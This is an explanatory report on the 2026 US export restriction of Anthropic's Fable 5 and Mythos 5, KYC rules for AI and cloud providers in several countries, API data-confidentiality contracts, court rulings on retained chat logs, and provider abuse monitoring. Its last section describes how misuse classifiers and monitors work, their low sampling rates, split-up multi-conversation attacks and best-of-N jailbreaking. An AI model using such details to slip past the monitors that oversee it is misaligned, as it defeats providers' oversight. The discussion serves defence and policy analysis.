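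BIS normally also considers which country a foreigner belongs to, because many exports need a licence for some countries and not for others. It goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an Indian who has settled permanently in Britain as British. The June order required a licence for every foreign country, so a foreigner's particular country didn't matter. Anthropic needed only to separate foreigners from people whom export law treats as American, but almost nothing that an AI API provider ordinarily collects shows which group a person belongs to.

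| Evidence | What it shows | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where a request came from | A foreign student in Boston appears to be in Boston, and a VPN or a customer's server can hide the user's location |
| Payment card | The bank and the billing address | US banks issue cards to foreigners, and one company card can pay for a whole staff |
| US driver's licence | Name, age and the state that issued it | States also license foreign residents |
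| Foreign passport | Citizenship of one country | The holder may also be a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee |
| US passport | US citizenship | It is good evidence, but many citizens do not have one and permanent residents cannot get one |
| Green card or proof of refugee status | Exemption from the deemed-export rules | A provider would have to ask for it specifically, and the holder's status can change |

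Anthropic's identity check accepts a driver's licence, so a person could pass it without revealing their citizenship. Requiring everyone to show a passport would be stricter but would wrongly exclude many people, such as a refugee in Ohio who could use the models lawfully but might have only foreign papers. To identify foreign nationals, Anthropic would have to ask everyone, including Americans, for proof of citizenship or immigration status.

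The order may also have restricted access by location. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter covered "sending or taking" the models outside the United States as well as releasing them to foreigners, though Anthropic described the order only as a ban on foreign nationals. An American citizen working in Paris would pass a nationality test, but giving her access might still count as sending the model abroad. A cautious provider would have had to check both her nationality and her location.

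Sorting API account holders by nationality would not have been enough. Suppose the six-person company that checks code for security holes is incorporated in Delaware and both its founders are US citizens. One of its programmers is an Indian citizen on a work visa, and one of the shops that use its app has developers in Manchester. All their requests reach Anthropic from the company's server under the company's key. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that the restriction could apply to any internal tool, automated agent or other system that passes prompts to a controlled model, and to foreign staff who use the model indirectly.

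Anthropic could have asked the company to certify that only permitted people would use the model. The company would then have needed the same evidence about its programmer and about every developer at every shop, and Anthropic would have had to trust the certification. Customers can register end users through optional profiles, but these have a field for country and none that proves citizenship. Even an employer may hesitate to ask its own staff for such evidence. The BIS guidance includes a question from an employer who believes that employment rules forbid it to ask for the personal details that a licence application requires. BIS replies that these details normally come from a CV or a background check.

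The order also took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even a check that takes a few minutes would have left most of them without access until they found the right document. Mythos 5 was simpler because it had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were, but large companies also employ foreigners.

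### How the order ended

Lutnick solved the problem for Mythos 5 on June 26 by requiring Anthropic to recognise approved organisations, which it could do, rather than know the citizenship of the people who worked there. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he sent a second letter with a list of organisations that no longer needed a licence for that model. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

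This spared the employees an intrusive check, but it gave the government control over who could be a customer. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model the same day to a short list of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

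On June 30, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day. In his letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and inform it of any malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

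Neither these commitments nor Anthropic's own, longer list includes identity checks. In its list, Anthropic promises the government early access to new models, prompt information about serious jailbreaks and misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. The promise to report malicious activity comes closest to a KYC duty, but the published terms do not specify whether a report must name the customer.

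Anthropic's technical remedy was a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The dispute began with a ban on foreigners and ended with a stricter filter on the prompts of all Fable 5 users. The filter does not require Anthropic to check users' nationality.

Anthropic published its new privacy policy four days before Lutnick's letter, so the dates do not fit Techzine's suggestion that the company rewrote the policy partly in response to the order.

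### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce could issue the same kind of order to any American AI API provider if its new reading of export law is correct. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) expressly exclude object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy.

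Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

The department's best reply is probably that rivals can copy a model through distillation. The 16 million exchanges that Chinese laboratories drew from Claude suggest that a user can extract something of the model itself. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, with difficulty, and the regulations still exempt object code. The analogy is fair, but it doesn't settle the question, because BIS wrote a specific exemption for object code and no such exemption exists for a model's answers.

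Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled tool for cyberattacks might count as technology. Commerce could then restrict dangerous answers without restricting the whole model. A provider whose safeguards reliably withheld those answers would have little reason to ask about the nationality of someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that the safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were.

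Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. On June 23, it filed a complaint asking a federal court in Washington to strike the order down. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Lutnick lifted the order a week after the filing.

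The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House passed in January 2026, would remove much of the doubt by authorising BIS to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over a network. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The bill would not by itself oblige AI API providers to identify their customers, but any control that BIS imposed under it could create the same practical need to do so as the June order.

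Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked about its legal basis, the technical evidence, whether other models had the same abilities, and the criteria for lifting it, but not how a provider is supposed to tell who is foreign.

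The government has not ruled out doing this again. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, developers can voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government would get the next company to cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to find out which of their foreign employees and contractors can access the most advanced models. Companies that follow this advice will start keeping nationality records, although no rule currently requires them to.

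### The US proposal for cloud companies

The US government had already drafted a rule that would have required cloud companies that rent out servers to identify their foreign customers directly. The rule began as a measure against hackers abroad, who were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to others, which left investigators with little to follow. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying these customers' identities.

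Egan and Heim proposed the idea for a different purpose in October 2023. They wanted compute providers to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. This would warn the government about sudden advances in AI. It would also close a gap in the export controls on chips, because a foreign company that could not buy the chips could still rent them through the cloud. Renting also has an advantage for the regulator, since a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time but cannot take back a chip it has sold.

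Later that month, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added AI training to the planned rules. On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal to carry out both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. In March, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, argued more broadly that compute providers could act as intermediaries between the government and AI developers by securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules.

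The proposed rule covered US companies that offer "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing power, storage and networks on which customers can run software they choose. It also covered their US resellers. Providers would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers, since hackers could otherwise have used a reseller that did not.

Each provider would have needed a written programme for verifying foreign customers. At a minimum, it would have collected the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number, the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, and the times of use. Most of this is account data and metadata, and none of it is customer content. But as with the June 2026 order, a provider would have had to ask every customer for enough information to tell which ones were foreign.

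BIS had consulted the industry in 2021 and received 21 comments. Companies said they had no standard set of data to collect from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Some predicted that the rule would fail because capable hackers would know how to evade identity checks. BIS responded in part by proposing to exempt providers from the requirements to identify foreign customers if the Secretary of Commerce found that they followed good security practices to deter abuse.

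According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the rule would also have required providers to report any transaction with a foreign person that they knew could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Knowledge included being aware of a high probability that a transaction could have this result, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by ignoring strong signs of it. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, Biden's order counted a model as large if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations on a sufficiently powerful cluster of machines.

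At a minimum, the report had to identify the foreign customer and disclose that the training run existed. BIS also wanted details such as the estimated amount of computation, the start and end dates, and how the customer would protect the finished model from theft. The provider could have estimated some of this from its billing records but would have had to ask the customer for the rest.

The third part would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts after an investigation. These measures could have applied to one foreign person with a record of malicious use, or to customers from a whole country where many malicious attacks originated.

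Most AI APIs would have fallen outside the rule, because their customers do not rent a machine to run software they choose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to identify foreign customers who rented servers, but a foreign customer who only sent prompts to Claude would not have triggered that duty. Extending the rule to APIs would have required changing its definition of the services it covered, and its duty to report training runs would have made little sense for APIs.

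Commerce has not put the rule into force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction to require reports on training runs. Trump's own 2021 order remains in effect. He listed it among the measures against malicious cyber activity in a Federal Register notice (2026) when he extended the underlying national emergency in March. Commerce could therefore still finish the parts of the rule on identifying foreign customers and restricting accounts.

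### China, India and the European Union

China imposes the most direct duty to identify users of AI services. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, images, sound or video, including systems that answer questions. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example by mobile phone number, identity card number or a company's registration code. Providers may not let unverified users publish information through the service. A phone number is enough because Chinese telephone companies must verify the identity of anyone who buys one, so the AI company can rely on that check and does not need a photograph of the user's face.

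China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, expressly include companies that provide a service through an API. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Under Article 14, a provider that finds a user breaking the law must keep records, report the matter to the authorities and act against the user, for instance by suspending the service. But Article 11 forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that could identify a user. Chinese law combines a real-name duty with at least a formal limit on what providers may keep, though a user who has to give a real name still has much less protection from the state than from the company.

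India's duty is narrower in whom it covers and more detailed in what they must record. In April 2022, CERT-In, the government agency that responds to computer security incidents, issued directions to data centres, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and VPNs. They must register:

- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers
- the dates of service and the purpose for which the customer wants it
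- the email and internet addresses that the customer used to sign up, with the time
- the internet addresses that the provider assigned to the customer
- the ownership pattern of the customer

Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. These rules cover four of the six KYC duties: identifying customers, verifying them, asking about their purpose and keeping records. The directions also require companies to report security incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, and to keep system logs for 180 days. The directions do not require a provider to read what its customers store or send.

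The customer-registration rule applies to an AI API provider only if the provider counts as a cloud company, a term that the directions do not define. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are clearly cloud companies. A developer that only sells answers from its own model could argue that it is not one, although many people would call its product a cloud service. The VPN companies ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN had promised their customers not to keep records of this kind, and they removed their servers from India in 2022 in response to the directions. Indian customers could still buy the service from servers abroad, so the government got less information about them than it had wanted.

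The European Union treats customer vetting as optional. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. It lists staged release as an example of a safety measure, in which the developer first limits API access to vetted users and then widens it as it gathers evidence from monitoring.

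Signing the code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Signatories must choose measures appropriate to the risks of their models, and they may filter prompts and answers instead of vetting customers. The code does not specify what vetting involves, so a developer could ask for a passport, a professional certificate or proof that a customer belongs to a known institution. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview would fit the example well. A developer that sold an ordinary model to anyone with a bank card would not break the code merely by failing to identify its customers.

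## What customers own and what providers must keep confidential

OpenAI tells developers who use its API, "Your data is your data." This could mean the customer owns its prompts and the answers. It could also mean OpenAI will not train models on them, will not store them, will not let anyone read them, or will not disclose them to anyone else. A customer can have any of these without the others, and most API customers have only some of them.

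A duty to monitor customers conflicts with providers' promises about storing and reading customer data, and a duty to report conflicts with their promises about disclosing it. Neither duty takes away the customer's ownership, which providers advertise most.

### Five claims in one phrase

The six-person company that checks code for security holes owns very little of what it sends, because the code belongs to the shops. The provider must still keep the code confidential, since the usual contracts protect whatever the customer submits. A provider may also be allowed to train on content that the customer owns. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can join a Development Partner Program that lets Anthropic train models on its content, and the customer still owns that content.

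A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. By default, OpenAI does not train on API content but keeps it for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse.

A provider can scan every prompt without storing any of them, because a classifier can label each prompt as it arrives and keep only the label. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI as reserving the right to run any business data through such classifiers. A provider can also store content without people reading it. In one arrangement, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs that its staff may not review unless the law requires it. A provider may therefore be truthful in saying that no person reads customer data, even though its software scans that data.

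Reading customer data is also separate from disclosing it to others. AWS's reviewers, for instance, can read Fable 5 prompts that Anthropic never sees, while a court can make a provider hand over millions of conversations that none of its employees has opened. A customer can also cause a disclosure by connecting an outside tool to OpenAI's API. The tool's operator then receives data and handles it under its own retention policy, even if OpenAI stores nothing.

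### What the contracts promise

OpenAI's public statements about ownership are broader than its contract. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, an organisation's data is "entirely owned by you". In the contract, OpenAI assigns its rights in the output, "if any", to the customer.

The table compares OpenAI's Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the supplementary terms, and AWS's customer agreement with its rules for Bedrock. The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 text. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that the January 1, 2026 version keeps the clause on owning outputs. A version that the US government approved in April 2026 for its own purchases keeps the other clauses, with a few additions.

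| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS (Bedrock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Customer keeps its inputs and owns the outputs | The same | AWS gets no rights in the content beyond those in the agreement |
| Permitted use | Providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing policies, preventing abuse | Exercising its rights and performing its obligations under the contract | Providing the service and obeying the law |
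| Training | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Only if the customer opts in | AWS does not train its models on the content |
| Safety exceptions | May keep abusive content after the contract ends and, in some cases, share information about it to prevent harm | May keep and review content sent to Covered Models | Automated abuse checks, plus staff review for models whose developers require it |
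| Disclosure under a legal order | Allowed, with reasonable efforts to warn the customer first | Allowed, with prompt notice and help in resisting the order, unless the law forbids notice | Allowed, with notice unless the law forbids it |

For KYC, the row on permitted use matters most. OpenAI lists abuse prevention among the purposes for which it may use content, so monitoring for abuse does not breach its contract. Anthropic reaches a similar result less directly, by making its usage policy part of the contract. Its customers must also answer reasonable requests for information, including requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also required customers to meet any "know your customer" requirements that export law imposed for their end users. Contracts can thus create KYC duties that no statute imposes, and pass some of them to the customer.

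OpenAI's exception for abusive content is broader than its name suggests. It covers anything that breaks the agreement's restrictions, including using outputs to build a competing model and evading rate limits. OpenAI may keep such content after the contract ends. If it has suspended or terminated the customer's access, it may also share related information where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

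Anthropic's confidentiality clause allows disclosure to employees, agents and advisers who need the information and are bound to keep it confidential, and otherwise only where a law or order requires it. In June 2026 Anthropic committed to telling the US government promptly about serious misuse, but a voluntary commitment does not clearly count as a legal requirement. Anthropic would therefore need some other part of the contract to justify handing over a customer's prompts. It could more easily report the technique without the prompts.

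An earlier version of AWS's documentation required customers to let AWS share their content with the model's developer before they could use Fable 5. AWS's terms also included an instruction to transfer the content to Anthropic, and ConductAtlas recorded that instruction as removed by early September. AWS dropped the sharing requirement within a few months, but customers owned their content both before and after the change.

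### Why the law does not treat data as property

A property right binds everyone, including people who have signed no contract. Most legal systems recognize no general property right in data, partly because copying information doesn't deprive the original holder of it. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained an examination paper, read it and meant to return it. An English court held that he had not stolen the information, because confidential information was not property that a person could steal.

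A general right would also let people own facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused copyright protection to the listings in a telephone directory, however much work had gone into collecting them. The European Union is a partial exception, because it gives those who invest substantially in building a database a separate right over the collection, though not over each fact in it.

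When OpenAI tells customers that they own their data, it is therefore mostly promising not to claim the data for itself. If a thief copies the data, the customer has to rely on other areas of law.

Copyright protects the code behind a shop's website, because a programmer wrote it, but not the fact that the login page has a security hole, which is what the shop most wants to hide. The model's answer may have no copyright either, since a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author. If Claude writes a list of security holes without any creative contribution from a person, Anthropic probably has no copyright to assign, which helps explain why both companies put "if any" in their contracts.

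Trade-secret law fits the shop's problem better. In broad terms, US and EU law protect information if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A shop that emailed its code to anyone who asked would fail the last requirement. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that a company loses its right in a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it.

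OpenAI and Anthropic accept a duty of confidentiality towards API customers, since their contracts count customer content as confidential information. Sending code through the API should therefore not end its secrecy. A programmer who pastes the same code into a consumer chatbot has a weaker claim that it is still secret. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, Anthropic may train on what consumers submit unless they turn this off.

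Safety monitoring does not by itself destroy a trade secret, because the provider's reviewers are bound to secrecy. But the customer must still take reasonable care to protect the secret. Courts judge what is reasonable partly by how valuable the secret is, so a company might send routine code under the provider's ordinary terms and keep its most valuable algorithm out of prompts. It should also control who has its API key and remove passwords from code before sending it.

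### Secrecy in law, medicine and banking

Lawyers, doctors and bankers have a duty of confidentiality even when no contract mentions it. They can send confidential information to an AI API only if their profession's rules allow them to share it with an outside supplier, and those rules usually set conditions.

In its 2024 formal opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A general line in the engagement letter is not enough. Section 203 of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime for lawyers and doctors to reveal what people have confided in them. Since 2017 the section has let them use outside service providers where the work requires it, if they bind those providers to secrecy. A US hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement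 with any supplier that handles patients' records for it. OpenAI forbids customers from sending it protected health information without one.

Banking is the closest parallel, because banks have long had to both keep their customers' secrets and monitor those customers. A Swiss banker who reveals a client's affairs can go to prison for up to three years. In the English case *Tournier v National Provincial* (1924), the court held that a bank owes its customers secrecy except when the law compels disclosure, a duty to the public or the bank's own interests require it, or the customer agrees. OpenAI's exceptions are much the same, as it may share information about abusive content when the law requires it or to protect other people or its own services.

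Banking shows that a company can monitor its customers a good deal and still owe them confidentiality. But a judge set the limits of a bank's duty in *Tournier*, and statutes now specify much of what a bank must report. An API provider largely writes its own exceptions to confidentiality and can change them.

### A customer with promises of its own

Suppose the six-person company has signed a contract with each shop, promising to use the shop's code only to look for security holes, to show it only to people bound to secrecy, and to keep no copy for longer than a day. Anthropic's commercial terms support the first two promises reasonably well. The third requires a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, because the company cannot promise the shops faster deletion than its own supplier provides.

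The company might then want to move to Fable 5.2, which finds more holes. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that Anthropic keeps this model's prompts and answers for at least 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some businesses. Anthropic's right to keep and review this content overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention. If the company switches without asking the shops, it breaks its contracts with them, but Anthropic does not break its contract with the company.

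If a customer has set its AWS account to zero retention and its software calls a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. This helps prevent the customer from accidentally sending data that will be retained. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention in workspaces that have access to Covered Models, so a customer with zero retention there must also change a setting before using those models.

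A second mismatch is that Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes, while the company's contract with a shop may run for a year. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement partly protected customers who had signed an individual order form, because later changes generally did not apply to it.

The company also guarantees to Anthropic that it has every right and permission needed to submit the code. If a shop sues Anthropic over code that the company submitted, the company must defend Anthropic and pay any damages, except to the extent that Anthropic's breach of contract caused the claim.

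If the provider leaks the code, the shop has no contract with the provider, and OpenAI's agreement expressly gives third parties no rights. The shop would probably sue the company, which would then claim against the provider. Suppose the company spends $500 a month on Claude, and a leak of unrepaired security holes costs a shop $200,000. Anthropic limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees, which would be $6,000, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement allowed claims for indirect losses after a breach of confidentiality but capped the total in the same way, except in cases such as gross negligence. A court could also order a provider to stop a disclosure, but that would not help once the code is public.

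So the provider's promise of confidentiality is legally binding, but a small customer can recover little in damages if the provider breaks it. A larger company can negotiate a higher cap on damages, while a small one can limit its exposure by telling the shops which provider it uses and what the provider may keep, and by capping its own liability to the shops.

### The order to preserve OpenAI's logs

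The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang had earlier asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the data of people who wanted it deleted, and OpenAI had not explained to her satisfaction why it could not. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

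The preservation order covered ordinary API customers as well as consumers. According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises software buyers, it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI did store Enterprise conversations, but Judge Wang clarified at a hearing that she did not mean to include them. ZDR traffic was excluded because OpenAI had no logs of it to preserve.

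OpenAI's continuing duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the logs already saved under the order and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought they were sufficiently protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the sample's use. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. The sample did not include API traffic.

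By the summer of 2025, a court had therefore suspended the 30-day deletion period for ordinary API customers, who were not parties to the lawsuit. OpenAI did not break its contract, which allowed longer storage when the law required it. But the six-person company would have broken its contract with its shops if that contract guaranteed deletion within 30 days without a similar exception.

Zero data retention (ZDR) protected customers because OpenAI could not preserve content it had never stored. That protection is weaker for the strongest models if the provider insists on storing content for safety. Even if a provider keeps prompts only to catch attackers, the opposing side in a lawsuit can ask a court for them. A provider cannot remove this drawback of mandatory retention by promising to use the data only for safety.

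### *United States v. Heppner*

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan considered whether conversations with Claude could be privileged. Privilege is stronger than contractual confidentiality because it can keep a communication out of court. A confidentiality clause restrains the provider, but a court can still order disclosure.

Bradley Heppner, an executive, faced charges of securities and wire fraud. Manatt's *Clicking “Ask AI” Can Nix Privilege, Court Warns* recounts that he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target of the investigation when he used the public version of Claude to prepare his defence. He later shared the 31 resulting documents with his lawyers, who conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

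Rakoff ruled on February 10 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected Heppner's conversations with Claude, and gave his reasons in writing a week later. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy let the company collect prompts and answers, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. He cited Stein's January decision on the ChatGPT logs in support. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Some of the prompts contained information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that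 Heppner had given up any privilege in it by sharing it with Claude.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator to speak to his lawyer would also lose the privilege. Their worry about confidentiality is reasonable. Email companies can also disclose messages when the law requires it, but courts do not usually treat a client's email to a lawyer as public for that reason. Heppner, however, was not using Claude to communicate with his lawyer, so the result follows from ordinary rules even without the argument about Anthropic's privacy policy. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) also rejects the claim that using AI for legal work automatically waives privilege.

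Other judges do not have to follow Rakoff, and at least one had already taken a different approach. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* contrasts the ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided a week before Rakoff's written opinion. In that case, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, and reasoned that work product loses its protection only when it reaches an opponent or is likely to.

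A business API contract addresses part of Rakoff's objection. Under its terms, Anthropic must not train on customer content by default, must keep it confidential, and must normally warn the customer before a compelled disclosure. A law firm that used Claude on these terms could argue much more convincingly than Heppner that it expected confidentiality. An opponent could cite safety retention and possible human review, although showing content to reviewers with a duty of secrecy is very different from making it public.

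Privilege also depends on who asked for the work, because the contract does not make Claude a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* quotes Rakoff's remark that in other circumstances Claude might arguably have functioned like a trained professional "who may act as a lawyer's agent". US courts already extend privilege to some accountants and translators who help a lawyer advise a client. A lawyer who directs the use of Claude under a business contract has the best claim to the same treatment, but Rakoff did not have to decide that case. The question hardly arises for the six-person company, because the shops' code was never a communication with a lawyer. Privilege therefore does not protect the code, and a court could order the provider to produce any copy it still held.

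## What providers inspect and how long they keep it

OpenAI stores most API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day storage compulsory for its strongest models, even for customers who had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Both companies argue that some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. Anthropic's published cases support that argument fairly well but offer much less support for the 30-day period.

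### From the first scan to a ban

When the six-person company sends a shop's code to Claude Fable 5, monitoring starts with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the request for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the topics that Fable 5's additional classifiers look for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. At launch, a request flagged for any of the first three went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The safeguard for AI development worked differently at first, but within two days Anthropic changed it to switch to an Opus model too.

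The classifiers need the full text only while the provider is processing the request, and Anthropic applies them to customers with ZDR too.

Providers can detect some material without records of what a customer sent earlier. Anthropic uses two such methods to find images of child sexual abuse. It compares the hashes of uploaded images with those of known images, and it uses a classifier to look for images not yet on any list. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports from hash matching and another 2,018 from the classifier.

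After inspecting a request, a provider can store the text, the classifier's output or both. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may contain both. A provider that stores only the output could count how often the classifier had flagged an account, but could not reread old requests after learning of a new kind of attack.

Software can then analyse many requests together. It needs a way to link them, such as an API key, an end-user identifier or a payment card, and something to compare, such as text, labels or timing. Identity checks help because a provider may never compare two accounts if it does not know they belong to the same customer.

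Providers do not necessarily analyse the text they store. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic its monitors examine, from all of it in one category to 0.02 percent in another. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of one risk all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2 percent. These rates apply to internal traffic, not to customers' requests, but they show that a provider can store evidence of an incident without detecting it.

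People review activity that the software finds suspicious. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged them, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Reviewers need some idea of what the customer does as well as the text, because dozens of questions about security holes look alarming if the reviewer doesn't know that the customer sells a tool for finding them.

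The provider can restrict or ban an account, warn victims or inform the authorities. For this it needs account data and enough evidence to justify the decision. If an attacker has been using a stolen key, the provider also has to separate the attacker's requests from the owner's, because banning the account would punish the owner for the attacker's actions.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3 percent of the number of appeals. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, because criminals can also appeal and honest users may not bother.

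### Two harmless questions

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of an attack that a single request would not reveal. In her example, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

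Suppose the two conversations take place on a Monday and a Thursday. Any system administrator might ask either question, so there is no good reason for a classifier to flag either conversation on its own. Together they look more like a plan to break in and stay hidden. If the provider deletes Monday's conversation on Monday, it can't connect the two on Thursday.

Asking both questions does not prove an attack, because a hospital's security tester might ask them too. So the provider may still need to know who the customer is.

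Anthropic's own example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1 percent chance of working, 300 of them have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. This is a weaker argument for storing text than Houze's example, because most of the failed variations would presumably set off the classifier, and a provider could spot the attacker by counting how often that happens. The text would mainly help the provider identify which variation worked and fix the weakness.

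Stolen keys are another reason to examine many requests together. An attacker with a customer's key may use it against that customer's own systems, data or staff. rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen such attacks in production and caught several only by looking across many requests over time.

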